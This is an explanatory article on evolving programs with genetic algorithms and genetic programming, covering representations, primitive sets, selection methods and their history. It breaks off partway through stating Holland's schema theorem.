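# Evolving software with genetic algorithms and genetic programming: methods, limits for open-ended learning, and the problem of opaque goals

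## What it means to evolve a program

A genetic algorithm is a search method that imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, makes altered copies of the better ones, and scores those too. In genetic programming, the candidates are computer programs, scored by running them. Program evolution is the broader term for any evolutionary search over programs, however the altered copies are made. *Genetic Programming* (McDermott and O’Reilly, 2012) lists applications including a spacecraft antenna, a factory schedule, an exam timetable and a piece of piano music.

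Evolving programs is attractive because a person need only recognise a good program, which is often easier than writing one. John Holland, who developed genetic algorithms, gives the example of sorting in his 1992 article *Genetic Algorithms*. Someone who doesn't know how to sort can still test a program that should put numbers in ascending order, by checking that each number in its output is larger than the one before.

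### The basic loop

Koza and Poli, in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, set out the procedure for programs, and with small changes it fits other candidates too.

1. The computer builds a population of random candidates. Nearly all of them perform very badly.
2. An evaluator, the code that tests candidates, gives each one a number, its fitness. The rule behind the number is the fitness function. A program usually has to run on several test inputs, the fitness cases.
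3. The computer draws parents by a lottery in which fitter candidates hold more tickets. The best candidate can lose and the worst can win.
4. Variation operators turn parents into offspring. Mutation alters a random part of one parent, and crossover combines parts of two. Some parents go through as plain copies.
5. The offspring replace the old population, which completes one generation. (In Holland's version they replace only the low scorers.)
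6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until a candidate meets the target or the run reaches its limit. The result is the best candidate from any generation, not necessarily the last.

A person supplies everything specific to the problem before the run starts by choosing the primitive set (the functions, variables and constants from which programs may be built), the fitness function, the population size and other settings, and the stopping rule. After that, people usually do nothing except perhaps end the run early. The programs in the first generation are effectively blind guesses, and the process gets going because some are less bad than others.

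### Strings with a fixed meaning

Suppose a school must schedule exams in algebra, biology, chemistry and drama, and has four slots: Monday morning, Monday afternoon, Tuesday morning and Tuesday afternoon. Two bits can name a slot (00, 01, 10 and 11, in that order), so eight bits describe a timetable. The string 00010110 puts algebra on Monday morning, biology and chemistry together on Monday afternoon, and drama on Tuesday morning. If twelve pupils take both biology and chemistry, and five others take both algebra and drama, this timetable has twelve clashes. The string 10001110 separates biology from chemistry but puts algebra and drama together on Tuesday morning, which makes five clashes. Cutting both strings in the middle and exchanging their right-hand halves produces two children. One, 00011110, gives every exam its own slot and has no clashes. The other, 10000110, still has five.

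The string here is the genotype, which mutation and crossover alter. The timetable is the phenotype, which the string represents and the evaluator judges. David Goldberg and Robert Lingle, in a paper from Grefenstette's *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* (1985), write the relation as *f*(*x*(*v*)): the values *v* in the string decode to a solution *x*, which has fitness *f*. Selection depends only on *f*, and variation acts only on *v*. Searching 256 possible strings doesn't require evolution, but forty exams would take 80 bits, giving more than 10²⁴ possible timetables.

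A fixed string can encode a surprisingly wide range of behavior. Holland describes an experiment by Robert Axelrod and Stephanie Forrest on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. They encoded a strategy as 64 bits, each giving the next move after one possible history of the last three rounds. That allows 2⁶⁴ strategies, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ (Holland's figure of 16 quadrillion is too low). From a small random collection, the genetic algorithm soon found tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Later it found an improvement that also exploited opponents who kept cooperating while the other side defected. But Axelrod and Forrest had fixed the meaning of each bit when they chose the code. The first bit always stood for the reply to three rounds of mutual defection, and evolution could not produce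 a strategy with a memory of four rounds.

### Programs that change their own shape

Genetic programming removes this limit by letting the structure vary along with the values in it. Holland points out that mating or mutating the text of a FORTRAN program would mostly produce something that isn't a program, so each program is usually stored as a tree instead. The tree for *x* + 1 has a plus sign at the top and two branches, *x* and 1. Crossover swaps a branch of one tree with a branch of another, and mutation replaces a branch with a new random one. If every node accepts numbers and returns a number, any branch fits anywhere and every child will run. Koza and Poli redefine division so that dividing by zero returns 1 instead of stopping the program.

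Their worked example is a search for a formula whose values match *x*² + *x* + 1 between −1 and 1. We can measure a formula's fitness by adding up its errors on five fitness cases, *x* = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so a lower total is better. The population might contain *x* + 1, with a total error of 2.5, and *x*·*x* + *x*, with a total error of 5. Crossover might swap the leaf *x* in the first tree with the whole of the second, producing (*x*·*x* + *x*) + 1, whose error is zero, and a bare *x*, whose error is 7.5. The successful child is larger than either parent, whereas every child of two eight-bit timetables has eight bits.

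Genotype and phenotype are closer in this case, because the tree that crossover cuts up is also the program that the computer runs. McDermott and O'Reilly call this a direct representation. In an indirect representation, the genotype is something simpler, such as a list of integers, from which the computer builds the program before testing it.

Genetic algorithms and genetic programming overlap. A 64-bit strategy for the prisoner's dilemma is a table of replies, which makes it a small program of sorts. Holland spent years on "classifier systems", sets of if-then rules in bit form that could in principle express any program. McDermott and O'Reilly use "genetic programming" for any evolution of programs, whatever the representation. For most purposes, it is enough to ask whether the search only tunes the entries of a design that someone has supplied or must also find the design.

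### Searching with nothing but a score

Most machine learning today uses a different search method, gradient descent. A neural network typically has a fixed structure and a long list of adjustable numbers. For each number, training computes the derivative of the error, which is how fast the error would change if that number changed slightly. Training then adjusts all the numbers by a small step in the direction that lowers the error. A single pass forward and back through the network computes all the derivatives, even when there are billions of them.

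There is no halfway point between a plus sign and a multiplication sign, so no derivative can indicate whether swapping one for the other would help. The same problem arises when the score is the result of a game or a reading from a physical device. Evolutionary search can still proceed because it uses what McDermott and O'Reilly call "black-box" feedback, which is just a score for each candidate. The tests are also independent of one another, so many computers can share them.

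Evolving a program takes many tests because each score rates the whole program without showing which part earned it. Gradient descent, by contrast, uses a derivative for every adjustable number. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) made the same complaint about teaching by reward and punishment alone, since the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Even a modest run with 1,000 programs, 50 generations and 20 fitness cases requires a million executions. Gradient descent is usually the better choice when derivatives are available.

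The number of tests needed depends on the problem. Another paper in Grefenstette's volume describes a favourable case, packing the rectangles of a circuit layout. With six rectangles, there were about two billion points to search, and roughly one in 7.5 million was a best solution. The genetic algorithm consistently found one after about 1,000 tests. This was a toy problem with a lot of symmetry, and according to the paper, methods that exploited the symmetry would be more efficient. On a more realistic layout, the population improved quickly for about fifty generations, then stalled for long periods as one configuration crowded out the rest. Keeping a population therefore reduces the risk of settling on a mediocre answer but does not remove it.

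### From Turing to Koza

The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer. In 1950 Turing proposed programming a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult's. He didn't expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would try one, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the "judgment of the experimenter" to natural selection. He expected it to go faster than nature, because an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness could probably think of a mutation to fix it. McDermott and O'Reilly recognise genetic programming in the passage, though Turing mentions neither crossover nor an automatic fitness function.

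Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, tried something narrower on an IBM 704 in the summer of 1957. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* (1958), he simulated a small computer named Herman, along with a "teacher" and a "learner". For each location in Herman's program, the method favoured the instruction that had most often accompanied a successful result. It had no population of competing programs and no crossover. In the abstract of *A Learning Machine* (1958), Friedberg claims only "limited success", and he told the newspaper that he was not satisfied with how the machine had reached its solutions.

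*Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) put the number of errors before the first success at several hundred thousand, on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could think of. A task made up of two such tasks would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million hours of computing. This estimate assumes that only complete success counts, so both parts must succeed in the same trial and their small probabilities multiply. The same year, Friedberg, Dunham and North reported in the second part of *A Learning Machine* that grading individual instructions could help, as could splitting a problem into parts and taking them in order of difficulty. With splitting, the parts no longer have to succeed in the same trial. Grading single instructions seems the weaker idea, since an instruction's value depends on the instructions around it.

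Holland blamed the poor results of the early evolutionary experiments on their reliance on mutation. By the mid-1960s he had developed a technique built around mating, and he set out its theory in his 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. He argued that crossover recombines compact groups of bits that work well together. In a six-bit string, only one of the five possible cuts separates a useful pair in the first two positions, while every cut separates a pair at opposite ends. Compact groups therefore tend to survive, spread and combine with other good groups in the offspring. Mutation has the minor role of keeping the population from becoming uniform, and in Holland's account it flips about one symbol in 10,000. His diagnosis is open to doubt, because McDermott and O'Reilly credit the first successful genetic programming to Lawrence Fogel, who evolved finite-state machines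 (simple devices that step between a limited number of states) in the 1960s, and work in Fogel's tradition typically did not use crossover.

Cramer (1985), in *A Representation for the Adaptive Generation of Simple Sequential Programs*, applied crossover to programs in tree form. He first wrote programs as plain lists of integers, but a useful stretch of list lost its meaning if it moved by one place. He therefore switched to trees and had crossover exchange whole subtrees. He tried to evolve a function that multiplies two numbers from little more than "add one", "set to zero" and "repeat". Each run had fifty programs and stopped at the thirtieth generation. The fitness function gave partial credit in stages, first for any activity, then for output that depended on an input, then for output that was a multiple of an input, and most for multiplication. These runs produced multiplication 72%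 more often than control runs in which only correct multiplication earned credit. This is decent evidence for graded scoring but weaker evidence that the method could solve harder problems, because Cramer remarked that it was difficult *not* to produce multiplication in his language.

The modern field dates from Koza's *Genetic Programming* (1992), a book of more than 800 pages. Researchers had already used trees and subtree crossover, and part of Angeline's (1998) survey covers the significant earlier studies. Koza's contribution was largely to apply one standard procedure to many problems in fitting formulas, Boolean logic and the control of simple robots. McDermott and O'Reilly credit him with the first solutions to several problems that became benchmarks. They add that he kept mutation to a minimum so that nobody could mistake the method for random search.

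Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used language models to alter programs. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve of May 2025, for instance, the Gemini model proposes the mutations, according to the blog A History of AI. Such a model can draw on what it has learned about code, which makes the search more like the one Turing described, in which the experimenter was free to choose his mutations.

Anyone who evolves a program still faces three practical questions: whether the search can find the program within the number of tests available, whether people can read the result, and, if the program is an agent that chooses actions in some environment, whether they can tell what it pursues. Holland saw the possibility of breeding programs whose structure "no person can fully understand" as one of the method's attractions, but people who have to repair or vouch for such a program may disagree. Turing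 expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though able to some extent to predict its behaviour. A fitness score does not help with that ignorance, because it measures how well the agent did in the tests, not what it was acting to bring about.

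## Choosing the form the programs take

Mutation and crossover work on the stored form of a program, so that form, chosen before the run starts, determines which new programs are one step away from an old one. Despite the name "genetic programming", people seldom evolve programs in ordinary programming languages. They more often use small languages made for the problem, as Langdon, Poli and colleagues (2008) point out in *Genetic Programming: An Introduction and Tutorial*.

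### One program in several forms

The formula (*x* + *y*)² looks like this in three common representations:

| Form | How it stores (*x* + *y*)² |
|---|---|
| Syntax tree, with each function written before its inputs | (× (+ x y) (+ x y)) |
| Linear instruction list | r0 = x + y, then r0 = r0 × r0 |
| Cartesian graph | 0 1 +, then 2 2 × |

In the instruction list, r0 is a register, a named storage place whose final content is the answer. In the graph, *x* and *y* carry the numbers 0 and 1, and each group of three symbols creates a new node by naming two sources and a function. The first group creates node 2, which adds *x* and *y*. The second creates node 3, which multiplies node 2 by itself. (Real Cartesian systems use an integer for the function too, so the whole program is a row of integers.)

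Suppose (*x* − *y*)² would score better than (*x* + *y*)². The list and the graph each need one change, from plus to minus. The tree needs that change twice because it holds two copies of the sum. Changing only one copy gives (*x* + *y*)(*x* − *y*), which is *x*² − *y*². If that formula is the better one, the tree can reach it in one step, while the list needs an extra instruction and the graph needs an extra node.

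Trees also suit crossover, since a branch that only computes a value computes the same thing wherever crossover puts it. Moving a section of an instruction list may change its result, which depends on what earlier instructions left in the registers. For example, reversing the two instructions in the table changes the result to just *x* + *y*. Lists are faster, because a computer can run evolved machine code directly but needs an interpreter for a tree. Langdon and colleagues put the difference at several orders of magnitude.

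Grammatical evolution stores a program as a list of integers and uses a grammar, a set of rules for writing legal programs, to turn the list into code. In McDermott and O'Reilly's example, an expression is either an operator followed by two expressions (option 0) or a variable (option 1). The operator is + (0) or × (1), and the variable is *x* (0) or *y* (1). To make each choice, the system divides the next integer by the number of options and picks the option whose number matches the remainder. The list 4, 1, 17, 61, 11, 8 has the remainders 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, which give × *y* *x*, or *y* times *x*.

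A grammar is a convenient place to put knowledge about the problem. If a signal is periodic, the grammar can fix the form *a* sin(*bt*) and leave only *a* and *b* to evolve. But Langdon and colleagues warn that such restrictions don't always make the search easier, since they can rule out the intermediate programs that lead to a good one.

Stack languages avoid both registers and grammar. Each instruction takes its inputs from the top of a stack of values and puts its result back there, so "x, y, add, duplicate, multiply" computes (*x* + *y*)². If the stack holds too few values, the instruction does nothing, so any list of instructions will run. Lee Spector's Push language has a separate stack for each type of value, such as whole numbers and true-or-false values, and another for code. A Push program can therefore assemble and run new code, and in some experiments programs construct their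 own offspring.

Whole source files are the hardest form to evolve, because a random edit to a C file will usually break it. GenProg, a system for repairing bugs, works around this by starting from the faulty program and copying or deleting whole lines. It alters only lines that the failing tests execute. According to McDermott and O'Reilly, it has fixed real bugs in web servers, Unix utilities and a media player. Repairing a program is easier than writing a new one, since nearly all of the code already works. Language models can change a file much more freely.

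### Closure and sufficiency

Koza set two requirements for a primitive set. The first is closure, which means that every function must accept any value that a function or terminal can return. (A terminal is a variable, a constant or a function without inputs, and sits at the end of a branch.) Without closure, crossover would keep producing programs that cannot run.

Mixing types can break closure. An "if" function needs a true-or-false test as its first input, but crossover may put a number there. The designer can treat negative numbers as false and all others as true, or replace "if" with a function of four numbers that returns *c* when *a* is less than *b* and *d* otherwise. Strongly typed genetic programming instead labels every branch with its type and allows swaps only between branches of matching types.

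Division by zero breaks closure in another way. The program 1/(*x* − 1) runs on the fitness cases *x* = 0 and *x* = 0.5 but fails at *x* = 1. The usual remedy is Koza and Poli's protected division, which returns 1 when the divisor is zero. Returning 1 is useful because *x*/*x* then equals 1 for every *x*, so the search can easily build that constant. But protection changes what the formula means. With it, 1/(*x* − 1) is −1,000 at *x* = 0.999 and 1 at *x* = 1, and anyone who copies the formula into a spreadsheet has to copy the protection as well. The designer could instead let programs fail and give them a very poor score, but if most of the population fails, nearly every program has the same score and selection has little basis for choosing between them.

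Koza's second requirement, sufficiency, is that some combination of the primitives must solve the problem. Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, *x* and a few constants cannot express the exponential function exactly, though they can approximate it closely. Leaving out loops can be worse. Suppose the task is to add up a list of any length, and the primitives include addition and the individual items but neither loops nor recursion (a function calling itself). Evolution may produce *a* + *b* + *c*, which fails on lists longer than three items but gets a perfect score if every fitness case has exactly three.

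People can guarantee sufficiency only for some problems. For example, AND, OR and NOT can express every Boolean function, meaning every rule that turns true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. A popular Boolean test is even parity, in which the program must return 1 if an even number of its inputs are 1. Even parity is difficult because changing any single input reverses the correct answer.

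Even a function set that can express a solution may give the search no guidance. For example, EQ, which returns 1 if its two inputs are equal, is enough on its own to solve even parity when the number of inputs is even. But Poli, Page and Langdon, in *Smooth Uniform Crossover, Sub-Machine Code GP and Demes*, cite a finding that programs built only from EQ either solve the problem or get exactly half the cases right, so selection has no basis for preferring one failed program over another.

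Well-chosen primitives can also greatly reduce the amount of searching needed. The programs that generated the evolved spacecraft antenna used commands such as "forward", which laid down a piece of wire, and "rotate". The computer then made four rotated copies of the resulting shape, so every candidate was symmetrical from the start.

### How many programs there are

Even a small primitive set allows an enormous number of programs. Take four functions with two inputs each, say the arithmetic operations, and two terminals, *x* and *y*. Let *T*(*d*) be the number of trees of depth *d* or less, where a single terminal has depth 0. A tree is either one of the two terminals or one of the four functions with a smaller tree on each side, so

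*T*(0) = 2 and *T*(*d*) = 2 + 4 × *T*(*d* − 1)².

| Maximum depth | Number of trees |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 1,298 |
| 3 | about 6.7 million |
| 4 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |

Trees of depth 4 have at most 31 nodes, but testing every tree up to that depth would take almost six years at a million trees per second. At depth 5 there are about 1.3 × 10²⁹ trees, and testing them at the same rate would take about four million billion years. Adding a fifth two-input function would multiply the count at depth 4 by about 24, which is a reason not to add primitives just in case they prove useful.

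These figures count different trees, but some trees compute the same function. The 18 trees of depth 1 or less compute only 14 functions because, for example, *x* + *y* equals *y* + *x*, and *x* − *x* equals *y* − *y*. The number of solutions also grows with the number of programs. Langdon and colleagues report that for programs without loops or memory, the share of programs that compute any given function settles to a constant once programs are long enough. Beyond that point, allowing longer programs doesn't make solutions rarer, although each program takes longer to test. The space is too large to try every program, but its size is a poor guide to how hard a particular problem will be for evolution, which depends more on whether programs close to a good program also tend to be good.

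### Locality and neutrality

A representation has high locality if small changes to the stored program usually make small changes to its behaviour. Evolution needs a fair amount of locality, because selecting a good program has no benefit if its offspring behave no more like it than random programs do.

The integer list for *y* times *x* has low locality. Changing its first number from 4 to 5 reduces the program to *y*, because the second number now selects a variable instead of an operator and the other four go unused. Changing the third number from 17 to 18 calls for a nested expression that the list is too short to complete. Some systems then continue reading from the start of the list, but here the program would never be complete, because each pass replaces one unfinished expression with two. McDermott and O’Reilly mention that grammatical evolution has been criticized for such disruption,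 though they also call it successful and widely used.

Ordinary programming languages have the same weakness, because a small edit can have a large effect. Suppose a program sets a total to 0, then loops through a list and adds each number to the total. Starting the total at 1 only adds one to every answer, but replacing the addition with multiplication makes every answer 0. Moving the line that sets the total to 0 inside the loop makes the program return the last number in the list, and deleting a bracket may stop it from running at all. This isn't a drawback for the programmers these languages were designed for, who know what each symbol does.

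Much simpler languages can also have low locality. If mutation replaces AND with NAND, its opposite, the output of that branch changes in every fitness case. Poli and colleagues made smaller changes possible by storing each two-input Boolean function as its truth table, a string of four bits that gives the output for each combination of inputs. AND is 1000 and OR is 1110, and flipping one bit changes the output for just one of the four combinations. This method needed an estimated 17,000 tests for a 99% chance of solving even parity for six inputs, compared with about 70 million for Koza's standard method. The smaller changes probably don't explain the whole improvement, because truth tables also make all sixteen two-input functions available, including EQ and its opposite, XOR, both of which Koza's set lacked.

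Neutrality is the extent to which a representation allows changes that have no effect on behaviour. In the integer list, changing the first number from 4 to 6 is neutral because the remainder stays the same. In a Cartesian graph, a node that no other node reads can change freely. Neutral changes use up tests without improving anything, but they can make a later improvement possible. Suppose mutation turns an unread node in the graph for (*x* + *y*)² into *x* − *y*. One more change, making the multiplication read that node as its second source, then produces *x*² − *y*². However, inert code, known as introns, can build up and make a program hard to read. Neutrality also makes a population look more varied than it is, since a thousand different programs may share a handful of behaviours.

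### Subroutines, memory and loops

Koza's automatically defined functions let evolved programs reuse steps instead of repeating them, as human programmers do with subroutines. Each program has a main tree and one or more function trees, which the main tree can call with different inputs. All the trees evolve together, and each function tree belongs to one program rather than to a shared library. The user can fix the number of function trees in advance or let variation operators add and remove them during the run. Many of these operators are deliberately neutral, meaning that they leave the program's behaviour unchanged at first.

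Parity shows why this should help. Koza's primitive set was AND, OR, NAND and NOR, from which XOR can be written as (*a* OR *b*) AND (*a* NAND *b*). Each input appears twice in that expression, so every further input more than doubles the length of the program. A five-input version that adds its inputs one at a time contains 46 references to them. With XOR as a subroutine, each further input adds only about one call.

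Koza's results, as Poli and colleagues report them, fit this explanation. For five inputs, automatically defined functions cut the effort by a factor of 14, from 6,528,000 tests to 464,000. For six inputs, they cut it from an estimated 70,176,000 to 1,344,000, though the standard method never solved that version. The benefit doesn't seem to depend on crossover. When Chellapilla repeated the five-input experiment using only mutation, automatically defined functions cut the effort from 2,100,000 to 126,000.

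However, the problem used in this comparison suits subroutines. All the evolved solutions that Koza described relied on a function equivalent to XOR or EQ, which means that much of the saving came from rediscovering a primitive he could have supplied. The problem is also extremely regular. Koza's chapter *Scalable learning in genetic programming using automatic function definition* likewise compares the two methods on three sizes of a problem with a great deal of symmetry and repetition. Subroutines would be less reusable on a problem whose parts have little in common.

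Memory is simpler to provide. Linear programs already have it, because a register keeps its value until an instruction overwrites it. Designers usually protect the registers that hold the inputs, so that an early instruction can't overwrite an input before the program uses it. Koza proposed automatically defined stores to give trees memory, along with evolved loops and recursions.

Loops and recursion allow a program to handle inputs of any size. Without them, a parity program works for only one number of inputs. Wong and Leung evolved a general solution that works through a list of inputs recursively. According to Poli and colleagues, Wong and Leung had to constrain the programs heavily to prevent endless recursion, and they built in a lot of information about the problem. Yu later evolved general solutions with less help of this kind.

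A program with loops may also run for ever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell in advance which programs will stop. The evaluator therefore needs a limit on running time, on the number of instructions or on the number of times a loop can repeat. It also needs a rule for scoring programs that reach the limit. Teller's approach was to give every program the same amount of time and then read its output register, whether or not the program had finished. Maxwell's was to pause programs, compare their scores so far, and give more time to any program that had used less than its rivals.

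Programs that never stop are common. Langdon and colleagues describe an analysis of random programs in a simple machine-code language with memory and jumps, where the chance that a program of *L* instructions will stop is roughly proportional to 1/√*L*. A program 100 times as long is therefore about ten times less likely to stop. The number of instructions that stopping programs execute tends to grow only as √*L*, which suggests that a fairly tight limit on instructions executed would cut off few of them. This may not hold for evolved programs, which are not random, and a tight limit will also fail correct but slow programs.

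## Selecting parents and producing offspring

After choosing a form for the programs, the designer must decide how the computer will pick parents and how it will turn them into offspring. Koza and Poli illustrate both decisions with a run of four programs and a single generation, small enough to check by hand.

### A complete run on paper

The target is again *x*² + *x* + 1 between −1 and 1, but a program's error is now the area between its curve and the target's, instead of a sum over five points. The run starts with four random programs and stops when a program's error falls below 0.01.

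| Program | Difference from the target | Error | Share of the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*x* + 1) − 0 | *x*² | 0.67 | 34% |
| *x*·*x* + 1 | *x* | 1.00 | 29% |
| 2 + 0 | *x*² + *x* − 1 | 1.70 | 21% |
| *x* | *x*² + 1 | 2.67 | 16% |

The first error is ∫₋₁¹ *x*² d*x* = 2/3. The second is ∫₋₁¹ |*x*| d*x* = 1, and the fourth is ∫₋₁¹ (*x*² + 1) d*x* = 8/3. The third takes more work, because the constant 2 crosses the target curve at *x* ≈ 0.618. The area is 1.515 to the left of the crossing and 0.182 to the right, which makes 1.70. (Koza and Poli print 1.67.)

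In a lottery, programs with lower error must get more tickets. The last column shows each program's tickets, calculated as 1/(1 + error), a common choice, which gives 0.60, 0.50, 0.37 and 0.27.

In the tutorial, the program *x* + 1 is randomly selected to be copied unchanged into the next generation, and 2 + 0, only the third-best program, is selected for mutation. The computer picks the leaf 2 and replaces it with a random branch, in this case *x* divided by *x*. With protected division, that equals 1 for every *x*, so the program becomes the constant 1 and its error drops from 1.70 to 1.00.

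The parents for crossover are *x* + 1 and *x*² + 1. The computer cuts the first tree at its plus sign and the second at its left-hand *x*, then swaps the two branches. One child is *x* − 0, with an error of 2.67. The other is (*x* + 1)·*x* + 1, which multiplies out to *x*² + *x* + 1 and has an error of zero, so the run ends.

Crossover broke up the second parent's *x*·*x*, and the *x*² in the child comes from multiplying an *x* from one parent by an *x* from the other. The final 1 comes from the second parent. Koza and Poli are therefore not quite right to explain this success as a combination of good traits, with *x*² coming from the second parent and *x* and 1 from the first.

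Real runs are much harder than this example. The two parents have five nodes each, so there are 25 pairs of cutting points, and seven of them produce the target. Few problems have so many solutions one crossover away from random programs. The constants are also convenient, because the tutorial allows any number from −5 to 5, and random draws would hardly ever give exactly 0, 1 and 2. In practice, a population has thousands or millions of programs, the evaluator estimates the area from dozens or hundreds of fitness cases, and runs rarely find an algebraically perfect formula.

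### Growing, cutting and mutating trees

The first program in the table came from the Grow method, which picks each node at random from all the functions and terminals until the tree reaches a depth limit, then picks only terminals. The Full method picks only functions until the limit, so every branch has the same length. Langdon and colleagues warn that the mix of functions and terminals strongly affects the trees Grow produces. With four functions and twenty terminals, for example, five trees in six would consist of a single terminal. Koza's widely used compromise, "ramped half-and-half", builds half the population with each method and varies the depth limit.

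Crossover has a similar problem. If every function takes two inputs, a tree has more leaves than functions, so cutting at random nodes often just swaps one leaf for another. Koza therefore suggested cutting at a function 90% of the time and at a leaf 10%. In the worked example, though, this would lower the chance of success from 28% to about 10%, since six of the seven successful pairs need a leaf from the second parent. Another version, size-fair crossover, uses the size of the branch it removes to limit the size of the branch it inserts.

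The worked example uses subtree mutation. Point mutation instead changes a single node, for instance from plus to minus, and keeps the tree's shape. Some systems also add small random amounts to the constants. Koza and Poli report that, in normal practice, crossover produces about 90% of each new generation, copying 8%, and mutation only 1%, with the rest coming from operators that add or remove subroutines. Langdon and colleagues report that mutation has since become more common, and language models are now also used as variation operators.

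### Selecting on a total score

The lottery in the worked example is fitness-proportionate selection. If a candidate has fitness *f* and the population's average is *F*, its expected number of copies in the next set of parents is *f*/*F*. With repeated random draws, the actual number can be far from this. *A genetic algorithm tutorial* (Whitley, 1994) describes a method that keeps it closer. A candidate with *f*/*F* = 1.36 gets one copy and a 36% chance of another, and one with *f*/*F* = 0.54 has a 54% chance of a single copy.

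Fitness-proportionate selection is sensitive to the scale of the scores. A program that scores 2 is twice as likely to become a parent as one that scores 1, but if the evaluator adds 100 points to every score, the two have almost the same chance. If one program scores 50 and the other 99 in the population score 1 each, the top program is chosen for about a third of the parent slots. Many systems therefore rescale the scores in each generation.

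Tournament selection avoids the problem by using only the order of the scores. The computer draws *k* candidates at random, and the fittest of them becomes a parent. The best candidate in a population of *N* wins every tournament it enters, and its chance of entering any one tournament is *k*/*N*. (If the same candidate can come up twice in one draw, the chance is 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)ᵏ, which is nearly the same.) These are the results for 1,000 candidates and 1,000 tournaments:

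| Tournament size | Expected wins, best candidate | Chance that the best enters no tournament | Expected wins, middle candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13.5% | about 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% | about 0.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.09% | about 0.1 |

Larger tournaments rarely miss the best program, but they also quickly remove average programs, along with any useful code they contain. Designers who want small tournaments can protect the best program by always copying it into the next generation. They can weaken selection further by using the version described in *An Overview of Schema Theory* (White, 2014), which compares candidates in pairs and uses a biased coin that sometimes selects the less fit one. Langdon and colleagues list tournament selection as the most common method in genetic programming, followed by fitness-proportionate selection.

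### Selecting one fitness case at a time

Both of these methods use a single number for each program, which doesn't show which fitness cases the program did well on. Lexicase selection keeps the cases separate. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) describes the procedure. The computer shuffles the cases before choosing each parent. It keeps only the programs with the lowest error on the first case, then the best of those on the second, and so on until one program remains. If several remain after the last case, it chooses one at random.

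Take three programs with these errors:

| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

If case 1 comes first, only C survives and becomes the parent. If case 2 comes first, C is eliminated and A and B tie. A then wins if case 1 is next, and B wins if case 3 is next. If case 3 comes first, B wins immediately. Across the six possible orders, A wins once, B three times and C twice.

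C has by far the highest total error, so it could never win a tournament against A or B. But C is the only program that gets case 1 exactly right, so it may contain useful code that the others lack. A and B have different chances of being selected here despite their equal totals, because B is the best program on case 3 and A isn't the sole best on any case.

Specialists like C seem to be an important reason lexicase selection works. Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019), in *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, tested this by preventing the method from selecting them, and its performance and the diversity of the population declined. That is better evidence than a comparison with tournament selection, which differs from lexicase in several ways.

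An older method, implicit fitness sharing, also encourages specialists by dividing the credit for each case among the programs that solve it. *Particularity* (2023) points out that this method can give little credit to a program that solves an unusual combination of cases. Suppose fifty programs solve only case 1, another fifty solve only case 2, and one program solves both. Sharing gives that program 1/51 of the credit for each case, or about 0.04 in total. Lexicase selection always selects it when those two cases come first.

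Lexicase selection is less useful when all the cases test much the same ability. It also works poorly when errors are real numbers, because exact ties are rare and the first case nearly always determines which program is selected. A variant called epsilon-lexicase deals with this by keeping every program whose error is close to the best. Another variant, down-sampled lexicase, uses only some of the cases for each selection.

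### Islands and grids

Any selection method that favours good programs will gradually fill the population with their relatives. With tournaments of two, the number of copies of the best program roughly doubles each generation at first, so its descendants could dominate a population of 1,000 in little more than ten generations. After that, crossover mostly combines programs with near-copies of themselves.

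One way to slow this down is to divide the population into islands, also called demes, which breed separately and occasionally exchange migrants. Suppose ten islands of 100 programs form a ring, and every ten generations each island sends its two best programs to the next one. A successful program needs nine migrations, or about 90 generations, to reach the last island. In that time the other islands can develop different approaches, and migrants that arrive later can cross with the programs there. The islands behave like one population if migration is very frequent and like ten separate small runs if there is none. Islands also suit computing clusters, since each machine can handle one island and little data has to pass between machines.

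MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, keeps variety in a more deliberate way. Its archive is a grid in which each cell stands for one kind of behaviour and stores the fittest candidate found with that behaviour. Suppose the programs control a two-legged robot and fitness is walking speed. The designer might describe a gait by how much of the time each foot touches the ground, and divide each measure into ten bands, which makes 100 cells. The search then repeats a short cycle:

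1. The computer picks a program at random from the occupied cells and makes an altered copy.
2. It runs the copy, measuring both its speed and how much each foot touches the ground.
3. If the cell for that gait is empty, or holds a slower program, the copy takes the cell. Otherwise the computer discards it.

A slow hop on the left foot never has to compete with a fast walk, because the two occupy different cells. Altering the hop may eventually lead to a gait that is faster than the walk, and at the end the designer has a whole collection of gaits to choose from. The designer does have to decide in advance which features of behaviour matter, and the grid grows quickly with their number. Six features with ten bands each would need a million cells. (Novelty search, a related method, rewards new behaviour and ignores fitness.)

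### Holland's schema theorem

These methods all assume that it is worth keeping different partial solutions in the population, so that crossover can combine them. The theory behind that assumption comes from Holland, who studied bit strings. A schema is a pattern that some strings share. If # stands for either bit, 11######### is the schema of all eleven-bit strings that begin with two 1s. Every eleven-bit string fits 2,048 schemas, since each position can either keep its bit or become #. Testing one string therefore gives a little information about all the schemas it fits, which Holland called "implicit parallelism".

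The schema theorem gives a lower limit on how many strings in the next generation will fit a schema, assuming fitness-proportionate selection and a single cut per crossover. White states it in this form, with some of the letters changed here:

expected copies ≥ *m* × (*f*/*F*) × (1 − *c* × *d*/(*L* − 1)) × (1 − *u*)ᵒ

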